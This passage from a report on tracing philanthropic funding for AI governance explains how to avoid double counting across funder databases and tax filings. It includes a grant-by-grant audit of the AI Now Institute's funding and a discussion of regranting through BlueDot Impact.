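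Other published figures allow a rough check of the $47 million. The fund reports making more than 150 grants, of which 46 appear on Manifund and average $100,000. The others, at least 104, would have to average about $400,000 to account for the remaining $42 million. The fund may well make its large grants through other channels, though. For example, it is a named backer of the UK government's Alignment Project, but nobody has published how much it gave.

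The fund also reports raising more than $30 million. For Trace's estimate of its giving to be right, the fund must have raised at least $17 million more than that minimum. Manifund, which runs Trace, expects the fund to give $40 million in 2026, based on private communication. Manifund therefore has two figures for the same year, and the lower one may cover only part of the year.

An auditor should put $4.6 million in the column for documented grants and $47 million in a separate column for estimates. Leaving out the estimate would make a fairly large funder look tiny. But if a single total combines both kinds of figure, readers will assume that a list of grants supports all of it.

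### Other records and their gaps

The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica runs Nonprofit Explorer, a free tool for searching tax filings. It contains digitised Form 990 data for returns the IRS processed from 2012 onwards, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Grantable organises the filings by recipient, so an auditor does not have to read every possible funder's return.

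Funders' databases are more up to date than tax data, but they often record a different stage of the grant. The MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration*, which lists its grants to a nonprofit that hosts technology projects, shows a two-year, $300,000 award in 2024 for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The tax data in Grantable's *Aspiration* show $150,000 from MacArthur for the same coalition that year. These are almost certainly the same grant, with the tax return showing the first payment, so counting both would give a total of $450,000 instead of $300,000.

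Programme totals can also mislead. Ford Foundation's *Awarded grants* lists $65.7 million in US grants and $3.7 million in international grants for Technology and Society, but notes that some programme funding is "not mutually exclusive". The combined $69.4 million includes technology grants unrelated to AI and leaves out AI grants made only through other programmes, so Ford's AI governance giving could be higher or lower than this total.

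Even lists that look complete can have large gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database had 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the fund's payout chart showed 823 grants worth $35.5 million. BlueDot Impact's web page for small "rapid" grants showed a total of 1,181, but the browsable list had only 851 entries, and the missing ones accounted for about 40% of the money. Manifund found both gaps by comparing each funder's list with the total that funder published elsewhere, a check that takes a few minutes and needs no outside source.

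In Britain, 360Giving helps funders publish their grants as open data in a common format, which makes funders much easier to compare. Its search tool, GrantNav, covers many funders. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Transparency* links to GrantNav and also offers the foundation's grants from April 2006 to December 2023 as a download. But publishing is voluntary, and the largest AI governance funders are American. Among them, the Hewlett Foundation comes closest to this approach, because it also sends its grant data to the information service Candid and to the International Aid Transparency Initiative.

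The Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik created, was a model for Trace and supplies some of its data. Naik asked Manifund to warn users that these data are preliminary and not fully vetted. Finding a grant in both places does not confirm it, because Trace may have copied the entry from the website. The auditor has to follow each entry back to where it was first published.

Recipients sometimes announce grants themselves, as the Partnership on AI did with its $500,000 from Humanity AI. These announcements help confirm individual payments, but recipients can choose which grants to announce.

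Volunteer-run databases often contain small mistakes. A check recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* found that the site had dated MacArthur's $2 million grant to AI Now to October 2025, although the source was from 12 February 2026. Humanity AI launched in October 2025, which may explain the error. To its credit, Longterm Wiki shows the failed check next to the record, but anyone who copied the entry without reading the note would still put $2 million in the wrong year.

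### A procedure for an auditor

The steps below work for a single recipient or for a whole field. A spreadsheet is enough.

1. Define the scope before collecting anything, including the years, the countries and what counts as AI governance. An auditor who decides hard cases later will be tempted to choose whatever makes the total more striking.
2. Search by funder and by recipient. For the recipient, try its current name, its old names and every organisation that has hosted it.
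3. Record the legal payer, the adviser and the donor in separate columns. For a grant that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended and Good Ventures paid, all three are known. For a grant from a donor-advised fund, the donor is usually "unknown", which is more useful than a blank or a guess.
4. Put commitments, approvals and payments in separate columns, and never add one column to another.
5. Look for entries that describe the same grant. Matching amounts are a clue, but the purpose and dates should match as well.
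6. Decide whether to count money when it reaches an intermediary or when it leaves, and remove the other set of grants from the total.
7. State how much of each general support grant counts, and apply the same rule to every funder.
8. Log the date of each check and save a copy of the page.

The last step guards against revisions like those in Coefficient Giving's lists. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks because the fund added seven grants from the first quarter.

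### The AI Now Institute, grant by grant

AI Now's funding is hard to trace because the money has gone through three legal entities. AI Now began in 2017 at New York University. It has operated independently since mid-2022, but its grants then went to its fiscal sponsor, a San Francisco nonprofit called Aspiration. Its own corporation became tax-exempt only in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile on a website about nonprofits.

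The scope here is every identifiable award to AI Now since 2017, and general support counts in full.

| Funder | Year | Awarded | Recipient named in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | 2017 | $1,500,000 | AI Now Institute |
| Ford (two grants) | 2017, 2019 | $500,000 | New York University |
| Ford | 2022 | $170,000 | Aspiration |
| Ford | 2023, increased in 2024 | $575,000 | Aspiration |
| Open Society (two grants) | 2023, 2024 | $650,000 | Aspiration |
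| Omidyar Network (two grants) | 2023, 2024 | $250,000 | Aspiration |
| Mozilla (two grants) | 2024 | $110,000 | Aspiration |
| MacArthur | 2025 | $300,000 | Aspiration |
| Ford (two grants) | 2025 | $1,382,500 | AI Now Institute Inc |
| MacArthur | 2026 | $2,000,000 | AI Now Institute |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | 2026 | $500,000 | AI Now Institute |
| **Total** | | **$7,937,500** | |

A single search of a funder's database can miss grants. The four Ford Foundation grants described earlier total $1,802,500, but Ford also gave $250,000 in 2017 (*For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate*) and another $575,000 (*Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*). The six grants total $2,627,500.

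Ford and MacArthur together supplied 62% of the recorded money. Both belong to Humanity AI, as do Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, so the pooled grant comes partly from existing supporters. Luminate belongs to the wider Omidyar group, and the two Open Society grants came from separate legal entities of the same philanthropy. Counting each legal payer separately would therefore make AI Now's funding look more diverse than it is.

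Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records one commitment of $1.5 million over 44 months. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists it twice with the same date, so adding the two entries would give $3 million.

Ford's $575,000 is also likely to be counted twice. The foundation's database has a single entry for the $300,000 approved in March 2023 and the $275,000 added in February 2024, while tax filings show the two amounts as separate grants. Someone who added the database entry to the tax entries would record $1.15 million.

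Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, is probably the legal payer of AI Now's $500,000 pooled grant. Some of the $2.3 million it received from the Packard Foundation may have reached AI Now through this grant, but only the $500,000 belongs in AI Now's record. An auditor who made all three mistakes would get a total of $12.3 million, which is 55% too high.

Separate grants can look like duplicates. A tracker might list both MacArthur's $2 million and the pool's $500,000 as "Humanity AI" grants to AI Now in 2026, and an auditor might delete the smaller one. Their purposes show that they are separate. MacArthur's grant is for work on national security, and the pooled grant is for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation.

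Another Ford Foundation entry, from February 2025, is for AI Now through Aspiration. It has the same title as the $575,000 grant and ends in January 2027, but its amount is $0, with no reason given. Ford may have cancelled the grant and paid AI Now directly once the institute had its own tax exemption. If the entry once showed a positive amount, anyone who saved it then and later added Ford's November 2025 grants could have counted the same money twice. A dated copy of the page would show whether the amount had changed.

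Almost a third of the total, $2,555,000, is recorded under New York University or Aspiration, so a search of recipient names for "AI Now" would miss all of it. Counting every grant to Aspiration would be worse, because Grantable records $13.5 million in grants to it between 2020 and 2025. Aspiration's projects range widely, and one of those grants was for work to end female genital mutilation.

Some grant purposes are too vague to show which project received the money. The New Venture Fund, a charity that hosts many projects, gave Aspiration $370,000 over 2023 and 2024 for "civil rights, social action, advocacy". AI Now might have received all of it or none. Grantable's page also gives purposes for only the 30 most recent of Aspiration's 50 grants. The other 20 include Luminate's $756,000 from 2021 and 2022, so the page does not show which projects that money supported.

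Subtraction can sometimes fill such a gap. Grantable lists seven grants from Ford to Aspiration, worth $1,475,000 in total. It shows the purposes of five, which add up to $1,105,000, so the two older grants must add up to $370,000. One of those two could be the $170,000 AI Now grant from 2022 in Ford's database, so the two records are consistent.

The largest uncertain item is a 2019 grant of $1,999,053 to study where the data for training and evaluating AI systems come from (Sloan Foundation, *New York University*). AI Now was at New York University then and the subject fits, but the grant's title does not include the institute's name. Including the grant would raise the total by a quarter, to $9.9 million. The auditor should list it as unresolved and ask the investigator, Jason Schultz, whether it funded AI Now.

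Tax filings confirm that funders have paid AI Now $1,585,000. Another $2,170,000 comes from older awards whose terms have ended, so the funders have very probably paid it. The remaining $4,182,500, more than half the total, comes from awards made since the start of 2025, and the filings that Grantable has collected do not show these payments yet. Holdings also has no tax return from AI Now's own corporation. The first return will provide a check, because the contributions on it should roughly match what funders report paying to the corporation.

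AI Now names its current supporters on its website but gives no amounts. It says it takes no corporate money and that funders generally don't earmark their grants for particular projects. The grant records mostly support the claim about earmarking, but MacArthur's $2 million is for national security work, and Mozilla's two grants were for a policy tracker and research on AI business models. Adding a figure to each name on the website would save outsiders most of the work described above.

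### When a grantee makes grants of its own

Regranting can distort a field-wide total. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million, and by 1 November 2026 BlueDot's two main grant programmes had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. A database that includes both funders' lists, as Trace does, will show $34.75 million unless someone corrects for the regranting.

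The size of the error depends on how much of BlueDot's grantmaking came from Coefficient's money. Call that amount *x*, in millions of dollars. The total without double counting is

25.6 + 9.15 − *x* = 34.75 − *x*.

If Coefficient's grant paid for all of BlueDot's grants, *x* is $9.15 million and the correct total is $25.6 million. If it paid only for courses and salaries, *x* is zero and the total needs no correction. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million altogether, and Coefficient's $25.6 million is 36% of that. If BlueDot spent every donor's money in the same proportions, *x* would be about $3.3 million and the total about $31.5 million. Coefficient has since given BlueDot another grant to take over its career transition funding, which will probably increase the overlap.

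An auditor can avoid estimating *x* by counting money either as it enters BlueDot or as it leaves, but not both. To measure what donors put into the field, the auditor would count the $71 million that went into BlueDot and leave out BlueDot's own grants. To find out who finally received money, the auditor would count BlueDot's $9.15 million in grants, plus what it spent on its own work, and leave out the gifts to BlueDot. The two totals will differ in any given year because BlueDot still holds some of the money.

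Timing also makes the duplicate easy to miss. Coefficient approved the $25.6 million in 2025, while BlueDot made almost all its grants in 2026. If annual tables count grants by approval date, the same dollar will appear once in each year and be counted twice only when the two years are added together.

### What funders would have to publish

An outsider could follow the procedure without detective work if each funder published these fields for every grant:

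- a permanent reference number
- the legal payer, and the adviser if that is a different organisation
- the organisation or project that does the work, and any fiscal sponsor
- the amount approved and the amount paid so far, with the currency
- the approval, start and end dates
- the purpose, including whether the grant is general support and whether it concerns AI governance
- the reference number of any earlier grant that supplied the money
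- the date and nature of the last change to the entry

Funders already publish many of these fields, though rarely all together. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* database, which it updates weekly, has a separate column for the fiscal sponsor. A column like this would let someone searching for AI Now find grants paid through Aspiration. The Ford Foundation's *General support for AI Now’s research on diagnosing the harms* lists the type of grant and its approval, start and end dates. Other Ford entries show increases and their dates. Payments to date and links to earlier grants are harder to find.

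Links between grants would do the most to prevent double counting, but they are the hardest field to fill in. An intermediary that receives general support from ten donors may not know whose money paid for a particular grant. It could instead publish each year how much of its grantmaking came from general funds and which institutions contributed to them.

The staff time needed is a weak reason not to publish the basic fields. If entering a grant takes ten minutes, the Tactical Opportunities Fund could list 150 grants in 25 hours, which is manageable even for a fund with about one full-time employee. BlueDot's 1,276 grants would take more than 200 hours by hand, but an organisation that handles so many applications should be able to export the data from its system. Writing a public explanation of each decision takes far longer, but none of the steps above requires it.

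Safety and privacy are more serious concerns. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees from January 2022 to April 2023 had asked not to appear in public reports. Their grants totaled $1.41 million, about 12% of what the fund paid out in that period. The average was roughly $27,000, so many of the recipients were probably individuals, who may have more to fear from a permanent public record than an institute does. Manifund publishes everything about the grants its regrantors make, but it accepts that this does not suit every grant and sends the unsuitable ones to other funders.

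Open databases make a publishing mistake harder to undo. If a funder publishes the name of a researcher in a repressive country and removes it a week later, the name may already be in Trace and in the files of everyone who downloaded Trace that week. Funders should check whether a grant record could endanger anyone before they publish it. For risky grants, they could wait to publish until the work is over or leave out the name permanently.

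The Long-Term Future Fund's report gives the total value of its private grants, so a reader can check the public list against what the fund paid. Coefficient Giving does not publish this figure for its own private grants. A funder with only one or two private grants a year would reveal too much by publishing a yearly total, but it could publish a combined figure every few years.
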